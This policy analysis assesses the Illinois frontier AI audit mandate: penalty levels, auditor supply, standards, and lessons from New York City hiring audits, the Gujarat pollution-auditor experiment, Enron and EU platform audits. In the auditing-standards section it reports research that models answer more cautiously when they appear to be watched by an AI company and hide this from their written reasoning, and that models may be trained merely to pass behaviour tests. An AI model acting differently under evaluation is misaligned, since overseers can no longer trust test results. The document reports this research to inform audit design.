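A company that cared only about money would compare the cost of the audit with the penalty for skipping it. If Birch hired no auditor in its first year under the Illinois Act, it would owe at most $1 million for the missed audit. The attorney general might also try to count the failure to publish an audit report as a second violation, for up to $3 million more. The audit costs $3.5 million in the rough budget, so Birch might save $2.5 million by breaking the law, or lose $500,000 if a court counted two violations. In later years the maximum penalty would be $3 million for one violation or $6 million for two.

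The $3 million that NetChoice warned about is the maximum fine for a repeat violation. The amount depends on severity, so a company that had searched in good faith for an auditor could argue for a small fine. The larger problem is that the penalties may be too low to make a reluctant company buy a serious audit.

Illinois could fix this with a daily fine, like the $1,000 a day it charges for a late disclosure statement. At $50,000 a day, a developer that went a year without an audit would owe about $18 million, and one that was two weeks late would owe $700,000.

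Most large developers probably won't skip the audit, even if the penalty would cost them less, because they would be easy to catch. The Illinois General Assembly requires the emergency management agency to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, and each of them has to post its audit report on its own website. A journalist could check the list against the websites and find a missing report in an afternoon.

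## Whether there are enough auditors and standards

A developer that can easily afford an audit still has to find a competent auditor. In May 2026 John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, complained that nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, CNHI reported. Lawmakers then added the competence rules, but CCIA and other trade groups still objected that no credible auditors or standards existed. Their objection is close to the truth for reviews of whether a model is safe enough, but mostly wrong about the compliance audit that Illinois requires.

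### What accountants mean by the phrase

American accountants adopted their first "generally accepted auditing standards" in the late 1940s. The ten standards mostly concerned the auditor's conduct. An auditor had to be trained and independent, take due care, plan the work, understand the company's internal controls, and gather enough evidence to support the conclusion. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has since expanded them into a much longer set of rules. A separate board writes the rules for audits of listed companies.

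Those standards are for financial statements, so they contain nothing about biology tests or model weights. But the institute also publishes "attestation standards" for examining other subjects, and one section covers whether an organization complied with a law, regulation or contract. This is very close to what Illinois wants. Bos overlooked these standards when telling lawmakers that the audits had "no defined methodology".

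Under the attestation standards, an accountant should accept the work only if the criteria are suitable, which includes being objective and clear enough for consistent measurement. A promise to publish the framework within 30 days easily meets this condition. A promise that the company "may" consult outside experts is too vague, so a careful accounting firm might ask the developer to rewrite it or might exclude it from the conclusion. This practice could partly make up for the lack of a rule against vague promises in the Illinois Act.

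It would only help if the auditor were an accountant, because state accountancy laws generally let only licensed firms issue reports under the institute's standards. A research group like METR could do the audit alone if a court took the Illinois phrase to mean whatever competent auditors generally accept, but not if the court read it in the accountants' sense. The safest arrangement is probably for an accounting firm to lead the audit and hire safety experts, which fits the Act's wording about "employing or contracting with" such people.

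### The AI standards an auditor could use now

An auditor also needs criteria to judge the company against. In Illinois, these are the state's own list of duties and the developer's framework, but several published standards could help with the details. The main international ones come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. Evaluators have begun writing standards too, and METR contributed to two of them, STREAM and AEF-1.

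| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US attestation standards | How to plan an examination, gather evidence and report on compliance | Everything specific to AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How a company organizes its management of AI, including responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews | How much risk is too much |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | The competence and conduct of firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001 | How to test a frontier model |
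| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Ways to identify, measure and manage AI risks, with a 2024 supplement on generative AI | Any pass mark |
| ISO/IEC 27001 (2022) | Information security, such as who can open sensitive files | Whether the defenses would stop a foreign spy agency from stealing model weights |
| STREAM (2025) | What developers should disclose about their tests for chemical and biological dangers | Whether the results are good enough |
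| AEF-1 (2025) | Minimum access, independence and openness for outside evaluations | Which tests to run |

Auditors have already used some of these standards at frontier developers. The certification firm Schellman checked the procedures in Anthropic's management system against ISO/IEC 42001 and certified the system in January 2025, well before Illinois passed its law.

Outsiders can learn little about catastrophic risk from the certificate, because the company decides how much risk it will accept. Birch, the invented company that skipped its quarterly reviews, might have trouble getting certified, while Alder might pass easily even though its textbook biology quiz missed the real danger.

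### Checking a promise and judging a safeguard

Checking whether Birch held its quarterly reviews is routine work for an accountant or a security auditor, perhaps with a specialist to explain the records.

The law firm Cooley tells clients that AI audits differ from familiar ones because they involve judgments about whether models are safe and safeguards work. That would fairly describe an adequacy review, but it overstates the difficulty of the Illinois audit, except where the auditor must decide whether a safety claim was misleading.

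Judging Alder's safeguards is much harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing could be "putting the cart before the horse" because the science of loss-of-control risk (the risk that humans can no longer restrain an AI system) is so young. Companies report how their models score on tests of good behavior, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks outside reviewers have valuable roles, but companies rarely make the kind of standardized claim that a reviewer could confirm or refute.

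CDT adds that people don't agree on what the key risks are or how they might arise. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defense contractor Booz Allen, says that many commercial evaluations fail to measure how often models introduce software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary between prompts (Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

Models may also act differently when an evaluator is asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that in August the research group Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who they appeared to be talking to. The average effects were small, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to be an AI company's employee. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones don't, which makes the effect harder to spot.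 Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, said, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

If Alder's auditor repeated a biology test and got a reassuring result, this would be one reason to doubt it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, would sample the model's behavior when it doesn't seem to know anyone is watching. Steinhardt objects that sampling past conversations won't reveal a new problem before it happens. Both have a point, and a state that required one of these methods by law would be taking a side in a dispute that researchers haven't settled.

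Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, points out that AI can write mathematical proofs in a form that others can check independently, but the general capacity to check AI systems is falling behind what they can do. Taylor, who set up the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, proposes public, standardized testing tools that include formal checks of a system's reasoning. These tools may work where someone can define the right answer exactly, but nobody has such a definition of "safe enough to release".

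### Counting developers and auditors

Illinois won't have its first list of large frontier developers until companies file disclosure statements in 2027. METR's February 2025 list of companies with published safety policies gives a rough idea of the number. It names eight: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Some of these may not have trained a model above the threshold, and companies not on the list, including Chinese ones, may since have qualified. Ten is a reasonable round number for planning.

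The rough budget for Birch earlier was for eight auditors working 500 hours each. Ten such audits would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 people working full time for a year. If a quarter of the team had to be experts in frontier safety, the ten audits would need the equivalent of five full-time experts. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) together have about 1.5 million employees. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported the bill, told WIRED that people broadly expect developers to use those firms, and that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, such as METR and Transluce, are another possibility.

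Even if this estimate is too low by half, finding people to check the paperwork shouldn't be a problem, but experts could be hard to find, especially if every developer wants its audit in the last three months of the year. The ten audits would then need 20 experts at once.

Conflicts of interest could reduce the number of eligible auditors. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's business product in 2024, and in 2025 Deloitte agreed to make Anthropic's Claude available to its more than 470,000 staff. If deals like these count as a "financial interest", a developer may have only two or three large firms to choose from.

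The specialist evaluators are tiny by comparison. METR, probably the best known, had 35 staff in August 2026, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). It couldn't hire enough people even though it advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR could raise the money it needed and would ideally grow many times over, but that there were too few qualified people.

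METR reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. For comparison, Miles Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote frontier audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported in January that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to pay for 14 staff over two years. The $13 million budget works out to about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, $71 million would pay for 35 people for more than four years.

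Not all of these groups want to be auditors, either. AVERI mainly designs standards for audits. METR said that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" (*Clarifying METR's auditing role*), although its work has grown since then. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, and it tentatively planned another for late 2026. So one small group can review four of the largest developers about once or twice a year if the developers cooperate.

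### Keeping up with new models

More demanding laws would quickly use up the available specialists. The Massachusetts proposal would require an annual compliance audit and, roughly every four months, an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk (Irwin, 2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*). Ten developers would need about 30 risk evaluations a year, or more if each had several models. METR's list of updates shows eight published tests or reviews of individual companies from January to early November 2026, six of Anthropic and two of OpenAI. That is far fewer than 30, although METR could do more than eight because it also spends time on research and incident investigations.

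Embedding evaluators at developers takes even more people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had brought six METR employees into its offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. That one placement uses about a sixth of METR's August headcount. Placing six evaluators at each of ten developers would take 60 people. Chiodo goes further and wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, because otherwise nobody can audit the roles that the audit team lacks.

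Evaluators doubt that they can keep up. Barnes told Business Insider that there was far more work than METR could cover. Nat Purser of AVERI told Irwin that continuous auditing was "a really intensive ask", though not an insurmountable one. These groups benefit from more funding and attention, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. But METR already has the money and offers salaries of half a million dollars a year, which suggests that qualified people are hard to find.

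AI companies and auditors recruit from the same small group of people. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer both technical questions and questions about a company's internal governance. People move in both directions. Barnes came from OpenAI, and Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR. METR says its base salaries are competitive with those of top AI companies, which presumably helps it recruit.

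The federal government would struggle to match these salaries. Its ordinary pay scale tops out just below $200,000, less than half of METR's top salary. This is a problem for the bills that would put federal evaluators inside AI companies. It also matters for a bill that Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are preparing. As Jacobs described it to Irwin, the government would do some of the verification until enough private organizations existed. That is a sensible way to handle a temporary shortage, but the government might have to pay special salaries or borrow staff from the same private evaluators.

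Demand for auditors may also come from outside the United States. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. These countries could share one evaluator's findings, but if each insists on its own evaluation, the shortage of auditors will get worse.

A small auditor also has to protect valuable secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An auditor that held test results from ten developers would be a more attractive target than METR is now.

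### New York City's hiring audits

New York City began requiring AI audits before auditors had agreed on how to do them. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing on July 5, 2023, an employer that uses certain automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city had postponed enforcement from January while it wrote the rules.

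The auditor's main job is to calculate "impact ratios". If a tool recommends 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The auditor reports similar figures for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

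The city's rules specified the arithmetic fairly precisely but left much else open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors could decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer could leave certain periods out of the historical data as long as it disclosed the choice.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the rules cover only tools that largely determine a decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. Outsiders therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, which is the problem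 the study's title refers to.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that New York City had not established an effective regime for auditing algorithmic bias. The interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and auditors had trouble getting data.

The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found weak enforcement as well. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the state auditors placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, three quarters went to the wrong place.

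The law did create business for auditors. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software their company, Eticas, built to help employers comply. They also collected audits from the law's first years and found problems with the choice of metrics, the reliability of the data and the inclusion of demographic groups. Eticas sells audits, so it benefits if people think audits need improving, but its complaints are consistent with those of the academic studies.

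New York City's mandate produced auditors who could do what the law specified, which was mostly arithmetic, but it did little to produce anything better. That is a bad sign for Illinois, which also specifies a modest task and, unlike New York City, has not told an agency to write rules for auditors. But the Illinois law covers perhaps ten companies instead of many thousands of employers, and its threshold depends on computing power and revenue, so companies can't exempt themselves as easily and a missing audit would be obvious.

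### Whether 2028 leaves enough time

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights holds that the mandate itself will produce the expertise, and other industries give this view some support. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, and the first audits of internal controls under it covered financial years ending from November 2004, after regulators postponed the date. That took 27 months, with an established auditing profession and a new board to write the standard.

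The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in October 2022, and the first audit reports on large platforms came out about two years later. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and Holistic AI, a much smaller specialist firm, audited Wikipedia. Nobody had audited a platform's "systemic risks" in this way before, but all four organizations found an auditor willing to do it.

The Pentagon's scheme for certifying its contractors' cybersecurity is a less encouraging example. The Pentagon published the first version in January 2020, but the scheme didn't begin to appear in contracts until November 2025. Much of the delay came from the Pentagon redesigning the scheme, so the example doesn't clearly show how fast auditors can train, but it does show that a government can spend years preparing an assessment system when it keeps changing what the assessors must do.

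Developers in Illinois could have 29 months from the governor's signature, rather than the year and a half to January 2028, because they can wait until December 2028 to hire their first auditor. That is slightly more time than companies had under Sarbanes-Oxley, and it should be enough for the audit the Act requires. Accounting and certification firms already know how to sample records and test controls, and each needs to hire or borrow only a few safety experts. California's deleted clause would have delayed the requirement until 2030, which might have produced better auditors, but only if someone had used the extra years to train them.

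The first reports will probably vary a lot. One firm may interview 50 people and another may read documents for a week, and both could plausibly say they followed "best practices". California's criteria for verification organizations, due in May 2027, and its later auditor registry may bring some consistency. Illinois could do more by publishing a sample audit plan in 2027, specifying the number of interviews, the records to sample and the expertise the state expects on the team. An agency would need a few months to write the plan, which would be useful even if it weren't binding.

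Requiring an adequacy review of every frontier model by January 2028 would be impractical. The available evaluators could not cover ten developers every four months, and they still disagree about how to test for some of the most serious risks. A legislature could start by requiring a yearly review of one fairly well-studied danger, such as help with biological weapons. Alder's quiz would be a good first case, because an experienced laboratory biologist could identify its flaws even while the science of losing control of AI remains unsettled.

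## Whether auditors paid by the companies they audit report truthfully

Even a competent auditor may report leniently on a client that can hire someone else next year. Suppose Birch, the invented company that skipped two quarterly reviews, gets an Illinois audit report that describes both lapses. Birch can't cut the auditor's fee in response, because the Act bans fees that depend on the result. But it can choose another firm for the next audit, and any firm that wants the job can read the published report and guess why Birch replaced its last auditor.

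The next auditor could please Birch without lying, by calling a skipped review immaterial or accepting Birch's explanation that "quarterly" was only a target. Outsiders would have trouble telling such leniency from honest judgment, so it's hard to measure how common it is. The best measurement comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the high court of Gujarat, an industrial Indian state, introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

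The scheme had more formal safeguards than the Illinois Act. Audit teams needed specified scientific degrees and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. But plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

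Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly put 233 under the new system, and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
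2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges, who never competed for these audits, made unannounced visits to measure 20% of the readings again. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

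Near the end of the study, the researchers back-checked a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, which made plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, they had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

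The new system cut such false reports by about 80% but didn't eliminate them. Auditors still reported 39% of their soot and dust readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked at the same time for plants that had hired them and plants the researchers had assigned to them. These firms reported more violations at the assigned plants. This matters for AI auditing because it means the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. A state that carefully vets auditors but lets companies choose among them may still get misleading reports.

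Plants also polluted less once the regulator could expect accurate reports. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction came from lower water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

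The most polluting plants had good reason to respond, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, more than 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For plants less than 50% over the limit, fewer than 10% were.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomized its timing. They also expected some of the changes not to work on their own. For instance, an auditor whose work nobody checks could take a higher fee and still report falsely, and random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. The researchers tentatively estimated costs of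 $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but stressed that these estimates rest on strong assumptions.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor the regulator chooses, and J-PAL reports that plants pay a fixed price.

### Enron and the inspectors of auditors

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, failed as Enron's auditor even though financial auditors have much more money and reputation at stake than Gujarat's pollution auditors. In 2000 Enron, an energy company, paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. When Carl Bass, an expert in Andersen's own standards group, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron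 complained and Andersen took him off the account.

That November Enron admitted that it had overstated several years of profits by almost $600 million in total, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Andersen's staff had meanwhile shredded Enron documents. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then Andersen had collapsed.

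Enron's fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole didn't depend on Enron, but the partners who ran the account did. A Big Four firm's size alone therefore wouldn't guarantee its independence from an AI developer.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors, rather than executives, must hire and oversee the auditor of a listed company. The auditor can't sell the company certain other services, such as designing its accounting systems, and the lead partner must hand over to someone else after five years. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress didn't require it.

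Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some audits, often risky ones, and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. They also look at how the firm trains and supervises its staff. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

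In 2024 inspectors found that auditors had lacked sufficient evidence in 39% of the audits reviewed, and in 20% of those by the Big Four's US firms. Those rates are alarming for a mature profession, but they don't mean that 39% of the accounts were wrong. Inspectors also pick risky audits to review, which raises the figure.

Research suggests that the inspections help. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies, some of them in countries that kept the board's inspectors out. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that the more than 600 small auditors who left the market after the Act tended to do worse work than those who stayed. Neither study used random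 assignment, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

Companies can also gain by changing auditors. *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) estimated that British companies would have received unfavorable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decisions about keeping or replacing their auditors. U.S. rules make a switch more conspicuous by requiring listed companies to announce it within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the old auditor.

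Inspections only work if auditors don't know what the inspectors will look at. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty after some of its senior staff had obtained the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's confidential list of audits to inspect and improved the paperwork before the inspections. The former board employees who leaked the information had either moved to KPMG or wanted to. If a state ever inspects AI auditors, it will recruit from an even smaller group of people, many of whom have worked for the companies or hope to.

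### What platforms' auditors found in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act has rules much like those in Illinois. A large online platform chooses and pays its auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The act also limits an auditor to ten years in a row with the same platform, and bars it from selling related services to the platform in the year before or the year after the audit.

Auditors paid by the companies they audit do report failures. In the second round of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, published in late 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). A single failed duty can be enough for a negative overall opinion, and auditors gave negative opinions on only 6% of individual duties. The most common failure was not promptly telling people who reported content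 what the platform had decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of the services a negative opinion on this duty.

The share of negative opinions on individual duties had fallen from 11% the year before. KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, calls this a steady improvement. It may be, but nobody back-checks the European audits, so the figures can't show whether platforms got better or auditors became more lenient. A regulator in Gujarat who saw only the auditors' reports would also have thought that most plants were clean. In the auditors' favor, Wikipedia went from no negative opinions in the first round to the largest share of any service in the second, without changing its auditor.

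Auditors were much more lenient about the Act's broadest duty, which is to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to elections, public health, children and the like. In the first round, only X received a negative opinion on it. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 of the first reports and found that most auditors had checked whether a platform had a documented process, not whether the process had found the right risks. An Illinois auditor would probably treat Alder, the invented company with the textbook biology quiz, the same way.

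The audit contracts help explain the auditors' caution. Holznagel (2025) points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY and Meta agreed in writing that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Where the law was vague, EY used Facebook's own definitions. For example, Facebook defined a "timely" response to certain user complaints as one within 72 hours. Several large accounting firms also declined to give any opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms.

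Some of this would have happened whoever paid, because the law is vague and the auditors were new to it. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They blame both the risk that auditors depend on the platforms and the use of techniques designed for slow-changing systems, such as financial accounts and IT controls. They propose that auditors create simulated users and watch what the algorithms show them. A platform's own explanations can be badly wrong. In one study they cite, TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

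Many auditors also refused to reach a conclusion on any duty that the European Commission was already investigating. An industry group of accounting firms had recommended this, arguing that the Commission might have evidence the auditor hadn't seen. EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions in its Facebook audit for this reason. Holznagel finds no basis in the Act for these omissions, and they involve the duties on which a second opinion would be most useful.

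FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, reached conclusions on matters the Commission was investigating. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms, content moderation and advertising contributed to systemic risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not produce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law, and then hired a different auditor, BDO. BDO followed the industry group's advice and gave no conclusion on matters under investigation. KPMG found that BDO gave no negative opinion on any individual duty, though BDO's overall opinion was negative because of the open investigations.

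Albert asks whether this amounts to "audit capture". X does appear to have replaced a strict auditor, although the Act allows the change and X may have had other reasons. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and the online marketplace AliExpress changed auditors. Pornhub has kept FTI even though FTI rated it non-compliant on protecting minors two years running (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Pornhub still refuses to check every visitor's age, although FTI rejected its argument that doing so would push people to less safe alternatives.

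Platforms can ignore a bad audit, at least for a while, and enforcement has depended on the European Commission's own work. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for transparency failures and has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal and unsafe products. In AliExpress's first audit, KPMG had withheld its conclusion on systemic risk because of the Commission's investigation. TikTok avoided a fine by making binding commitments on advertising transparency, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

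The Digital Services Act now applies to an AI developer too. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI will have to hire an auditor for it. Audit reports for the first designated platforms came out about 19 months after designation. On that schedule, OpenAI's would appear around March 2028, possibly before any report under the Illinois Act.

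### Which AI laws address which part of the problem

Gujarat's reform changed several incentives at once. The AI laws and bills each change one or two.

| Part of the problem | What Gujarat's experiment did | AI laws and bills that address it |
|---|---|---|
| The fee depends on the result | Flat fee from a central pool | Illinois and the New York bills ban such fees |
| The company can replace a strict auditor | Random assignment | California's AB 1, through evaluators assigned by the state |
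| The auditor wants other business from the company | Nothing specific | Illinois bans financial interests, but may not cover consulting |
| Nobody repeats the auditor's work | Unannounced back-checks | None directly; SB 1047 and the New York bills let officials read the full report |
| A false report costs the auditor little | Pay tied to accuracy | SB 1047's fines; loss of accreditation in New York or of a license under the June federal draft |

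Illinois's ban on result-based fees prevents the most obvious form of corruption, in which a company pays only for a good report. It would not have stopped Enron from paying Andersen $25 million for its audit, since nothing suggests that the fee formally depended on the outcome. The $27 million for other work might have counted as a financial interest, depending on how a court read the term. The law would also have allowed Andersen to audit Enron while hoping to keep it as a client.

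Illinois could make it harder for a developer to replace a strict auditor while still letting the developer choose. It could copy the American rule for listed companies and require a developer that changes auditors to explain why and include the old auditor's reply. It could also require the developer's independent directors to hire the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

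SB 1047 would have fined auditors for outright lies, but only if someone discovered them. Suppose an auditor makes $200,000 in profit a year from a developer and expects to keep the client for five years, so a favorable report protects $1 million in profit. If the auditor has a 5% chance of being caught in a knowing misrepresentation and the fine is $100,000, the expected fine is only $5,000. The auditor's reputation also suffers only if someone notices. An auditor who was lenient and called Birch's skipped reviews immaterial probably wouldn't have broken the rule at all.

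Registration and accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors and let the state revoke the credentials of dishonest ones. But the false reports under Gujarat's old system came from certified auditors, so credentials alone may not be enough. California's registry and New York's proposed accreditation will do more good if the state regularly re-examines some of the audits. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to do this, modeled on the American accounting board and able to revoke accreditation.

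The state wouldn't need to do many back-checks. If ten developers each had one audit a year and the state repeated parts of a random 20% of those audits, it would do two back-checks a year. An auditor with three of the ten developers as clients would have about a 53% chance of a back-check on at least one of its audits. Illinois officials can't do back-checks now because they never get the full report.

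State assignment, as in AB 1, comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, because the developer can't replace a strict evaluator. But a state can assign people who are too busy or too friendly. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, a particular worry with embedded evaluators. Rotating evaluators every few years would help, though each new one would need months to learn the company's systems.

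### How AI developers differ from textile plants

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of auditors, while Illinois may have ten developers and a few qualified audit firms. If three firms shared ten developers, each would have three or four clients, and losing one would cost it a quarter or a third of its business in this field. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing credit rating agencies paid by the companies they rate with an agency paid by investors. The company-paid agencies were relatively more generous when they plausibly had more business at stake.

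One advantage of a small market is that everyone would hear about a scandal. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to discipline auditors better in concentrated markets, but add that recent American history shows reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

Random assignment also works less well with few auditors, because conflicts of interest might leave only one or two firms for a given developer. Taking the choice of auditor away from English local councils didn't produce enough auditors. A central body appoints the auditors of nearly all councils and sets the fees, but only a handful of firms do this work. For the 2022–23 accounts, auditors finished on time at 5 of 467 public bodies. People disagree about how much to blame low fees, staff shortages or complicated accounting rules.

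A pollution reading is also much easier to check than a safety judgment. In Gujarat, a second person could repeat the measurement at the same chimney ten days later, and a back-checker at Birch could look for minutes of the quarterly reviews. But if two biologists disagreed about whether Alder's quiz was adequate, both could be honest. Paying auditors to agree with a back-check might then teach them to guess the other expert's opinion, so Gujarat's accuracy bonus suits simple compliance checks better than adequacy reviews.

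Honest reports may also have less effect in Illinois than they did in Gujarat, where the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. The Illinois attorney general can seek a fine of a few million dollars. A developer might pay the fine and carry on despite an accurate and damning report, as Pornhub has carried on without age checks.

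## What auditors need to see, and what outside reviews of AI companies have found

Even an honest auditor can misjudge a company that shows them very little. In 2026 a few AI companies gave outsiders much deeper access than before, so there is now some evidence of what outsiders find with that access and what companies still withhold.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditors in other industries give either "limited" assurance or the more confident "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale with more levels for frontier AI, in which each level adds to the access at the level below. The costs in the table are their estimates, given "with very high uncertainty".

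| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the conclusion is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on and off; an organization chart and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | The auditor found no glaring problem in one system; the finding dates quickly |
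| 2 (moderate) | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, safety cases, decision records, staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | It can expose sloppiness, broken policies and cherry-picked tests in the areas examined |
| 3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full model internals, internal messages about safety, and any system or decision the auditor asks about | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | It is very likely true, and most concealment would come to light |
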